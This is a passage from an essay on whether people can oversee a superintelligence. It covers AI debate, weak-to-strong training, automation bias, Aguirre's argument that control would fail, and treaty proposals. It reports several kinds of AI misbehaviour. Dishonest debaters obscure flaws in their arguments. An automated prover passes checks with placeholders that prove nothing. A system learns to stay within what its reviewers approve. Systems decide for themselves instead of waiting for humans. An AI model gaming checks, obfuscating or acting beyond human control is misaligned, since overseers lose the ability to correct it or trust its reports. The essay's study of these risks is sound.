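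Volunteers tried to shrink the code by deleting whatever the final theorem didn't use, but they could remove only about 8%, and their version never compiled. Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, then rewrote it with his colleagues and Claude. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that they cut it from 17.4 million lines to about 76,000. The short version builds in an hour or two on an ordinary machine, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. The short version has also passed computer verification, according to 自由時報's *Claude再推進黎曼猜想研究 1700萬行證明程式碼大幅縮減至7.6萬行* (2026).

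Sernau's team also released a longer edition for human readers, with about 300,000 lines of code, explanations and a guide to navigating it. Jay estimates that the short version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. That estimate relies on Alpöge's joke, and the same calculation with 60,000 pages gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because the short version presumably packs more into each line.

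The rewrite is good evidence for Barak's side. For proofs, a checker largely removes Weizenbaum's worry about changing programs that nobody understands, since anyone can change the code and run the checker again to learn whether it still proves the theorem. Here people verified the result first and are only now beginning to understand it, with help from the same AI system that produced it. However, there is no such checker for most of what societies would want from a superintelligence.

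### Debate between stronger systems

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way for a person to judge answers she couldn't have found or checked alone. Two AI systems argue for different answers, each pointing out flaws in the other's case. She picks the winner, which training then rewards. Irving and his colleagues hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the best strategy.

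Debate can also let a judge settle a dispute over an argument too long to check in full. Suppose a system defends a dam's design with a calculation of a million steps, and its opponent says there is a mistake. The opponent says which half of the calculation contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. Because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, 20 rounds are enough to narrow the dispute to a single step, which is all the judge has to check.

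Debate works if the opponent can find the mistake. A dishonest system might build an argument so tangled that its opponent can tell there is a mistake but can't locate it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a form of debate to deal with this, in which one system breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest system can win without much more computing power than its opponent, as long as the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Nobody knows how many real arguments meet that condition.

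Experiments have given mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they couldn't read. People answered correctly 88% of the time after watching two AI systems debate, compared with 60% without help. But the debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real, whereas most political arguments aren't checked this way.

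*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well oversight holds up as the gap in ability widens. It scored overseers and the systems they oversaw on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, where a player with a 400-point advantage should score about ten times as many points as the opponent. It then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a total gap of 400 points if each system in a chain oversaw a slightly stronger one. The estimated success rate was about 52% in debate, but only 10% when the overseer had to find a deliberate security hole in code, and larger gaps lowered the rates further. These were simple games with fairly weak models, so the exact figures won't carry over to superintelligence, but the results are a reason to take Altman's idea of limiting the gap seriously.

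### Training on weaker supervision

A weak supervisor might also train a strong system directly. If the system can already do a task well, the supervisor's flawed examples may be enough to show it which task people want done.

Burns and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by having a model about as capable as GPT-2 label examples and then training the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training recovered:

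share recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (student's best possible score − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor scores 60 and the student could score 90 with perfect labels. If the student scores 84 after learning from the supervisor's labels, the training has recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80%. Burns and colleagues came close to 80% on language tasks, using a method that encouraged the student to favour its own confident answers. They did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task nearer to the judgements that matter in government.

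Wen, Ankner and colleagues went further in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) by removing the human labels altogether. Their method has a model search for a set of answers in which each is easy to predict from the others and none conflict. This worked as well as training on correct answers for questions about common misconceptions and for checking school mathematics. But it brings out only ideas that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method couldn't find it.

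That limitation matters because a society's values may look arbitrary to a system that doesn't share them. These experiments also depend on an answer key, which the researchers hid from the supervisor and used afterwards to measure how well the training worked. People wouldn't have an answer key for decisions that only a superintelligence could make.

### How well models judge safety research

Research on AI safety is an awkward test for this approach, because people would need good safety research to know which systems to trust. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well models can judge such research by having them choose between two proposals in each of 92 pairs and comparing their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

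Those percentages come to about 55 pairs for the best model and 71 for humans. Tossing a coin would usually match between 37 and 55 pairs, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. In a November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang found that two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

This weakens the hope that AI inspectors will soon be able to tell people which research to believe. It is less damaging to Barak's plan, because an inspector could be very bad at picking promising proposals and still notice that a minister had moved public money into a private account. People familiar with the field also disagreed with the experts' labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs, so there may be no single standard for a model to learn.

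### Relying on what nobody can examine

In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) thinks institutions are already starting to accept judgements they can't examine. Park imagines a model that advises on military logistics or financial risk and is right often enough to become indispensable, and calls it "a dangerous bargain" to depend on such a model without being able to understand it. When the model makes a serious recommendation, somebody has to be able to ask what it optimised, what evidence it left out, and whether it answered the question people asked.

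Park's remedy is close to Barak's. He wants AI systems to state the claims that a decision depends on in a form that a machine can check, so that officials don't have to rely on a fluent explanation. But he doesn't think checking can replace human understanding, because experts have to build and maintain the tools. When one team had an automated system translate a proof about distances between points into Lean, the system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. Another team finished the translation only by assuming two of the deepest results without proof. Human mathematicians could recognise both problems, and Park worries that the United States is training too few of them.

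Park's point weakens the claim that people can stay in charge of systems without understanding them, but doesn't refute it. A country might need a few thousand people who understood the checkers and didn't work for the companies they were checking, but it wouldn't need millions who understood the systems themselves.

### How reviewers drift into approval

Even a reviewer who could catch a system's mistakes may stop looking for them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Many radiologists went along with wrong suggestions even though they could see the scans themselves. The most experienced classified about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%.

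Habit seems to have the same effect. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) that new users of its coding tool let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, so many had probably moved from approving every step to watching for trouble. That can be sensible when most steps are harmless, but it's more dangerous if the rare bad step looks like the others.

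Management scholars call the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking a "zone of indifference". Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to AI agents, which will generally obey an instruction unless it breaks a fixed rule. Harm can spread as agents pass a slightly wrong instruction along without questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when a request is ambiguous, even if it breaks no rule. A human reviewer could have a similar zone, consisting of the recommendations that look normal enough to sign. A system that learned what its reviewers usually approve could stay inside that zone without meaning to deceive anyone.

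Reviewers also need the power to act on what they see. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) discusses the difference between oversight, which means monitoring what others do, and control, which includes the ability to constrain or stop it. An organisation might keep a person in the process who has no useful oversight or control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the system and its owners by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

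In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. US crash investigators criticised Uber for failing to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, since she had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, which was to monitor a machine for hours when she rarely had to intervene.

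Employers can test whether their reviewers are still paying attention. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans, and managers count how many the screeners catch. A hospital could likewise put 50 deliberately bad recommendations into a reviewer's queue, with safeguards to stop anyone acting on them. If she caught 20, she would have missed more than half. Such tests are cheap and probably worth running wherever human review is supposed to protect people, but they work only for mistakes that somebody already knows how to recognise.

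### A theorem and a policy

Suppose a legislature asks a superintelligence to design a housing benefit that helps those most in need without discouraging work. The system returns 900 pages of rules. A checker could prove that the rules never contradict each other, that no family loses money when a parent works an extra hour, and that the payment software does exactly what the rules require. It could also prove that the scheme stays within budget, given a forecast of who will apply. Such guarantees would be valuable, and governments rarely have them today.

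They wouldn't establish that the policy was a good one. The forecast could be wrong, and nobody would know for years. Even if the forecast were perfect, people would disagree about who is "most in need". One party might mean the families with the lowest incomes this year, and another the children with the worst prospects, so the same 900 pages might meet one definition but not the other. Park argues more generally that a valid proof can rest on false premises or faithfully answer a badly specified question.

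Mathematicians can agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says without having a proof of it, but a policy has no agreed specification to check it against, and much of politics is an argument about what that specification should be. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people should specify the values themselves when success is a matter of preference. A legislature could do that for the housing benefit by debating the definition of need, voting on it and leaving the other 899 pages to the system. It would still be governing in a real sense, even if no legislator could follow how the system arrived at the rules. But if the legislators found the definition too hard and asked the system to write that as well, they could check its work only against their own moral judgement.

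## The case for not building such systems, or building them later

Some researchers and campaigners think the only secure way to keep people from depending on a superintelligence is not to build one, because every other safeguard has to work on a system that already outthinks the people relying on it. Some of them would never build one, while others would wait until people could choose the terms and still had the power to refuse.

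### Why Aguirre thinks control would fail

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, made this case in *Control Inversion* (2025). He says people have meaningful control of a system only if they can do five things:

- comprehend what it is doing
- change its goals
- set boundaries on its behaviour
- override its decisions
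- shut it down in an emergency

Comprehension is only one of five requirements for control, so a system that people understood perfectly but couldn't stop would still be out of control. Aguirre thinks people could not achieve this level of control over a superintelligence.

Part of Aguirre's argument assumes a contest between people and a faster, more strategic system they are trying to restrain. That part doesn't apply to a system that is willing to obey. But he argues that control would fail even with perfect alignment, because people and the system would differ so much in speed, complexity and depth of thought.

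He illustrates this with a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the office, or ten 40-hour weeks. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435* that her staff find well-meaning ways to bypass her so that they don't have to wait. Suppose they need one decision from her for every eight hours they work, which is 9.6 minutes of her time. If each answer takes her ten minutes, they will spend over half their time waiting. A rival company whose staff guessed what their boss wanted would get about twice as much done.

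In a July 2025 interview on the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, Aguirre said that even a willing system would have to guess what people wanted. If someone told it to invent a fusion reactor, it might have to wait hours or days to learn whether they wanted 10 gigawatts or 100, so it would probably decide for itself. He compared a well-aligned superintelligence to parents, who try hard to keep their children safe but aren't under their children's control.

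A well-disposed system would accept new goals, respect its boundaries and let people switch it off, but this control might have little practical effect. People would still struggle to follow what the system was doing, because good intentions wouldn't make it slower or simpler. They could override a decision, but by the time they heard about it, the system might have done the equivalent of ten weeks' work based on it. Competition would also still push people to delegate decisions to the system.

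But the company outruns its chief executive only because someone lets it act without approval. Aguirre himself says that a system that has to keep coming back for approval runs at human speed. The speed gap is therefore a strong reason not to build a superintelligence that acts on its own for long periods, and a weaker reason not to build one that only answers questions. An adviser can also end up deciding a great deal, as in the example of the finance minister's budget, but the minister has a week to think about it.

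Aguirre concludes that AI will increasingly "absorb power" instead of granting it to users as a tool does. A sufficiently autonomous system takes over the choices its user would have made. If he's right, the first country to build a superintelligence would soon lose control of it.

He leaves open one technical route to control, building formally verified systems with extreme care and expanding their abilities gradually. He says this would require the industry to reverse its priorities almost completely. Computer-checked proofs have improved a great deal since he wrote that, but proving a theorem is still very different from proving what a trained network will do in a situation nobody has described.

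### Is there another stable plan?

Mowshowitz wrote in December 2026 that, as far as he can tell, every alternative to handover is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. He would welcome a better plan.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes keeping AI systems under direct human control and giving them the duties of a professional adviser, including loyalty, transparency, and obtaining informed consent for important decisions. People would also get advanced forecasting tools to help them see where a decision might lead. These duties would be useful in a hospital, but people can't give informed consent to something they can't comprehend, and the forecasts might come from another system that they can't check. A competitor could also gain an advantage by ignoring the duties, so somebody would have to enforce them everywhere.

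Boaz Barak hopes that aligned systems could stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. People might then still make the important decisions, but their safety would depend on the leading systems, which is a trust handoff in Kokotajlo's sense. OpenAI's proposal to limit the gap between AI and people could avoid this dependence, but only by leaving the most capable systems unbuilt, at least for a while.

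These examples support a weaker claim than Mowshowitz's. People probably can't stay in control without some limit on how capable AI becomes, but that limit might not have to be a total ban.

A ban could be unstable too, because it has to hold every year. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing in any given year, the chance that it would last 35 years would be

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49.

In practice, a decision never to build superintelligence might only delay it. The delay could still be very valuable, depending on what people did with the time.

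### Two conditions for lifting a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed it. In the organisers' own polling, which Mowshowitz cites in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

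The requirement for public support partly addresses Teslo's complaint that nobody asked humanity about a handover. The requirement for scientific consensus is harder to interpret, because if Aguirre is right that superintelligence can't be controlled, an honest consensus will never form and the ban will be permanent. Someone who would accept a reliably good but uncontrollable superintelligence, as Alexander might, will find this condition too strict.

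Neither condition requires people to understand the system's reasoning, and neither would prevent dependence after the ban ended. People might depend more on a safe, controllable and popular superintelligence than on any other kind. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a 2026 declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats both conditions but also says that people should have the authority and capacity to understand and override AI systems.

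### How a prohibition could work

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people went on using today's AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to carry out the halt.

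The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would be fairly strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as it would allow.

Governments could enforce this because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would monitor how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden group of 16 would reach the banned level after

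10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 62.5 million seconds,

or about two years.

However, better algorithms let developers get more out of the same computing. Suppose research halved the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. After ten years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 10²⁷ today, and the limit would no longer prevent much. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well, though compliance with those restrictions is much harder to verify than the location of a chip.

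They thought the design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that new methods could weaken it. They also wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research. Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work by August 2026, so there may not be much time left.

The AI Futures Project prefers the negotiated slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040 by agreeing to severe limits on AI progress and robot production. The group considers this plausible enough to aim for. A commenter on the announcement objects that the plan assumes politicians will have adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. The commenter says politicians actually treat AI and relations with China as separate issues, and might well take over the AI companies before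 negotiating.

In the scenario, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. The group later suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with domestic rules.

### What AI companies have done so far

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world lacks the tools to slow AI progress deliberately across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. So far, companies have mostly slowed down alone and briefly. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. When Anthropic made temporary changes to its pace in September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed predictable and verifiable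 pacing rather than ad hoc decisions.

In a 30 November announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

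The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the true figure is probably slightly higher. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the postponed run can use what the researchers discover.

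Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay could take away much of a company's lead, however, and still hardly change when the world gets a dangerous system. Better security would also be useful even if it added no delay, so it would be unfair to judge it only by the days it adds.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous frontier model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the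 risk of disaster. By the same estimate, a 60-day wait would add 126 days, or about a third of a year.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He says Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when he needs to stop the car.

### What people would lose by waiting

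In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the good AI could do. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A rough calculation shows how much this might matter. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would cost 300 million lives. There are about eight billion people alive, so the delay would save more of them than it cost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than

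300 million ÷ 8 billion = 3.75 percentage points.

Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. At that level of risk, a delay would have to remove more than a third of the risk to be worthwhile, or less if future generations also counted.

This calculation makes a long delay much easier to justify as protection against extinction than against dependence. If someone were confident that a superintelligence would treat people well, and objected only to living under it, they would have to say that self-government was worth 300 million lives. Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned that misaligned systems would take over, and they don't make this argument about self-government.

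Narrower AI could reduce the harm from waiting. Aguirre's favourite example is AlphaFold, a system that only predicts the shapes of proteins. He would let systems be highly intelligent, general or autonomous, but not all three at once. If narrow systems could prevent two-thirds of the deaths in the delay example, the delay would lead to 100 million deaths instead, and it would only have to reduce the risk by 1.25 percentage points. But nobody knows how much of medicine narrow systems could cover.

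### Rivals who carry on

Amodei's other main objection is that authoritarian states might build AI first. Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and they say even a joint pause would need global enforcement.

Whether a joint pause could last depends partly on what governments think they would gain by cheating. Suppose a government values the possible outcomes like this, as long as whoever builds superintelligence can control it:

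| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government stops | 3 | 1 |
| Government races | 4 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The government and its rival each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if neither had raced.

Now suppose whoever builds the system has a probability p of losing control of it, which leaves everyone with 0. If the rival stops, racing is worth 4 × (1 − p) on average and stopping is worth 3, so the government should stop if p is more than 25%. If the rival races, the government still does better by racing. It would therefore keep to an agreement only if it could tell that its rival was doing the same, which is why Scher and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly.

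These payoffs are invented, but they show why Aguirre's argument matters to diplomacy. A government that believed him would have little to gain by cheating, whereas one that thought it could control a superintelligence might sign the agreement and cheat.

### Who would enforce the ban

Enforcing a ban would take a great deal of power. Two governments would lead the body that decided what everyone else could build, while their intelligence agencies tracked down chips and their inspectors decided which research was too dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit that this would create some authoritarian risk, though they think the present course creates more. Pettit's worry about unchecked power would also apply to the enforcers, especially in their power over countries that had no seat on the executive council.

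The enforcers would at least be human, and they would need the cooperation of thousands of officials and of other governments. People have removed such institutions before. The 16-chip limit also wouldn't affect laptops. But a body that could ban research for decades might find reasons to keep the ban after the danger had passed, so a treaty should probably specify who could lift it and on what evidence. The Future of Life Institute's two conditions are a start, but they don't specify who would judge whether a consensus existed.

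### Dependence on weaker systems

A ban on superintelligence wouldn't change the figures in the insurer's calculation. The insurer's AI system only had to process claims more cheaply and accurately than its staff, and existing kinds of AI could plausibly do that. If the staff got out of practice, withdrawing the system would still cost $95,000 a day. Hospitals, banks and armies could also rebuild their work around systems that the ban allowed, and after 20 years they might find it nearly impossible to stop using them.

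A limit on capability would still make that dependence less dangerous. If AI stayed roughly as good as it is now, human experts could keep judging much of its work, and they would have years to learn how it fails. Institutions could also adapt to a technology that wasn't changing every few months. But people would have to use that time to train staff and preserve other ways of working. If they spent it handing AI every task the ban allowed, they would be less able to refuse a superintelligence when the ban ended.

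## Whether people could know that a system's ethics are sound

A delay would be most useful if people spent it finding out whether a superintelligence's moral judgement deserved their trust. Ethics has no equivalent of a proof checker, so people would need other evidence that a system's ethics were sound before relying on them.

### Why moral deference seems different

Most people will take an umbrella because a forecaster predicted rain, even if they know nothing about air pressure. It seems much odder to believe that something is morally wrong only because someone else said so. The philosopher Alison Hills gives an example in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat, but realises that it raises a moral question. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a friend, who tells her that it is wrong, and she believes it.

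Hills accepts that Eleanor might know that eating meat is wrong, if her friend is reliable. But Eleanor doesn't understand *why* it's wrong. For Hills, understanding why would mean being able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and work out what the same reasons imply in similar cases. If someone offered Eleanor oysters, she'd have to ask her friend again. Hills thinks understanding matters because people should do the right thing for the right reasons, and Eleanor can't do that without knowing those reasons.

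Sarah McGrath's "The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference" (2009) considers people who defer on a moral question even though they already know the ordinary facts. A doctor defers about medicine when she asks the kidney system how long a transplant will last, and about ethics when she asks it whether young patients should come before old ones. McGrath's puzzle is that if there are moral facts, some people should be better than others at finding them, and deferring to those people should be as sensible as deferring to a forecaster.

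In a 2011 paper on moral expertise, McGrath points out that people can't check someone's moral judgement without relying on their own, whereas anyone can check a weather forecast by looking out of the window. This difference might explain the unease.

David Enoch replies to the critics in "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014). Suppose he has to decide whether to support a war, and a friend's judgements about wars are more reliable than his own. Enoch thinks he should defer to the friend, because deciding for himself would make him more likely to support an unjust war. The people who would be killed in such a war bear this extra risk, and all he gains is a decision that is more fully his own.

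This is a good answer to Hills, since a patient who dies because his doctors preferred their own moral reasoning has a serious complaint. But it doesn't remove McGrath's difficulty, because Enoch needs grounds for thinking that his friend is more reliable. If he gets them by looking back at earlier wars and deciding that she was right, he is using his own moral judgement.

### The identification problem

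People willing to defer to a moral expert still have to identify one. They recognise other experts mainly by their track records, but few moral judgements have outcomes that all sides accept as a test. For example, a hospital can count how many years its patients lived after a transplant, but it has to decide what fairness is before it can measure how fairly it chose them.

A little probability theory shows what a substitute test would have to do. If a system passes a test, then

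odds that it is sound = previous odds × (chance that a sound system passes ÷ chance that an unsound one passes).

When a system passes a test of its ethics, people learn much from the result only if an unsound system would probably have failed. Suppose they think the system is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and 95% of sound systems would pass. If only 5% of unsound systems would pass, a pass raises the odds that the system is sound to 19 to 1. If 95% of unsound systems would pass, the odds stay even, however demanding the test looked.

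### Easy cases, consistency and persuasive reasons

People could test a system by checking whether it agrees with them about easy cases. Nearly everyone thinks a hospital shouldn't auction kidneys or refuse patients because of their race, and people should reject a system that disagrees. But a system trained on a vast amount of human writing will be able to predict the answers people expect, whatever its own aims are.

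Models' answers may also be biased towards what is presented as expert opinion. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models questions along with earlier answers attributed to friends, human experts or other models. The models followed answers labelled as coming from experts significantly more, even when those answers were wrong, on moral judgements as well as on reading and reasoning tasks. If a model is partly copying experts, its agreement with them is weak evidence that it judges well.

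People can also be wrong about cases they find easy. A panel of educated Athenians in Aristotle's time would probably have approved a system that accepted slavery and rejected one that condemned it. A system that judged better than its testers would lose marks for disagreeing with them, as it would under the agreement targets in Utah's pilot.

Consistency is another possible sign that a system's ethics are sound. If a system ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above generosity, it should rank honesty above generosity. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses this property, called transitivity, as a test of moral competence. Inconsistencies are informative, and models have many of them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found gaps between the abstract principles models endorse and their judgements about particular cases.

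Passing a consistency test is less informative than failing one, because bad values can be consistent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. This Caligula could rank every option without contradicting himself, perhaps more easily than a decent person who cares about several things that conflict.

A more promising test is whether the system can give reasons that people still accept after thinking them over. If it can, they no longer have to defer, because they have judged the reasons for themselves. But a system might persuade people without giving them good reasons. In a 2023 experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 767 Americans considered whether to sacrifice one life to save five after reading advice from ChatGPT, which had argued for both sides on different occasions. The advice influenced their judgements, yet 80% said they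 would have reached the same conclusion without it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a later experiment in which the advice influenced people's judgements even when it came with no argument.

A society could take years to reflect, rather than the minutes people had in these experiments, and could have rival systems attack each argument. But a superintelligence would presumably be far more persuasive than ChatGPT was, and it could give each listener a different argument. *Tracing Moral Foundations* cites research on "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their justifications to the apparent identity of whoever is asking. A utilitarian and a devout Catholic might accept the same policy for reasons that contradict each other. They could discover this by comparing the arguments they were given, so the test would work better if people reflected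 together.

These tests are still worth running because each would rule out some bad systems, though they would be least useful against a capable system that was trying to pass them.

### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

The philosopher Benjamin Lange sets out when people should defer to AI on factual questions in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025). He starts with the argument from track records. Suppose a system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree about 23 times:

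- The system will be right and the doctor wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 × 100 = 19 cases.
- The doctor will be right and the system wrong in 0.05 × 0.80 × 100 = 4 cases.

The doctor will do best by always adopting the system's answer, unless she can tell which four cases those are. Philosophers call this view preemptionism, because the expert's judgement replaces a person's own reasons instead of being added to them.

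Lange thinks preemptionism is riskier with AI than with human experts. People may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know. The system may also answer without the hesitation or visible reasoning that can reveal a human expert's mistake. And if a doctor replaces her own reasons with an unexplained answer, she no longer has any reasons for her decision.

He would have people treat the system's answer as strong evidence to weigh alongside their own. They should normally defer to a system of demonstrated reliability, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

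- The question lies outside the area where people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The person has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange believes that few current systems qualify for deference, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close. His conditions are a useful guide to ethics, though he isn't writing about it. The kidney system could be shown to forecast survival well, but it couldn't be shown in the same way to give the right weight to waiting time. On Lange's account, doctors could therefore defer to its forecasts without deferring to its judgments about fairness.

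People would seldom have reasons that a superintelligence had failed to consider, except perhaps reasons drawn from their own experience. For example, patients know what years on dialysis are like, and a system might understand kidneys perfectly without knowing that.

### Conitzer's ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer assumes that a superintelligence would willingly follow people's instructions, and asks whether people could give it sensible ones. It would probably have options that people had never imagined and that didn't fit their concepts. A human author can't give examples of such options, so Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes short fictional memoirs by those humans.

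In one scenario, humans loyally build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but never study disease because the ants have no concept of it. A fungus then destroys the colonies. In another scenario, humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside ant colonies so they have anteaters to kill. The ants couldn't understand what a farm was even if someone explained it.

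Restrictions make the humans safer for the ants but less useful to them. If the humans are allowed only to give information, they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. If they are allowed to take only actions that the ants would recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal drug.

In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. It decides, after some controversy, that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. The council's task resembles Yudkowsky's proposal that a system should work out what people would want if they knew more. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would no longer be much like an ant.

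People trying to judge a system's ethics face the same problem as an ant, to which the farm and the antifungal laboratory would look equally baffling. Ants that banned everything they couldn't understand would lose the drug, but if they allowed it all, they might get the farms.

People have language and science, though, and can learn a lot from a patient teacher. Conitzer considers whether superintelligence might never get entirely beyond human understanding, but sees no reason to be confident of this. He points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. Even if people couldn't understand a superintelligent system, many of the results they care about would be familiar, and they might still notice, for example, that fewer people were dying.

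Conitzer thinks much depends on moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence would be more likely than people to discover them, and might be inclined to act on them. People might then feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But he adds that the right thing might be to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards. Someone who would reject that outcome wants a system that is good *for people*, which may differ from one whose ethics are correct.

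### Whether intelligence would make a system ethical

People would have less need to test a superintelligence's ethics if intelligence tended to produce good ethics. The philosopher Steve Petersen argues for a version of this link in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), using assumptions he thinks Bostrom accepts.

Petersen starts from the difficulty of writing down a complex goal. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether to count staples, or clips too small to hold paper. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the system would have to learn what its goal was. Petersen thinks it would do this by looking for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and possible goals until they fit together.

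A coherent plan also has to fit with the system's future goals, or its later self will undo it. But software can be copied, split and modified, so there is no sharp line between a system's later self and a successor. Petersen extends this backwards to the system's human designers. The system would see them as its predecessors and try to make its goals fit theirs. It would find no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's either, so it would end up looking for a coherent way to respect everyone's goals. He thinks this search for coherence is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

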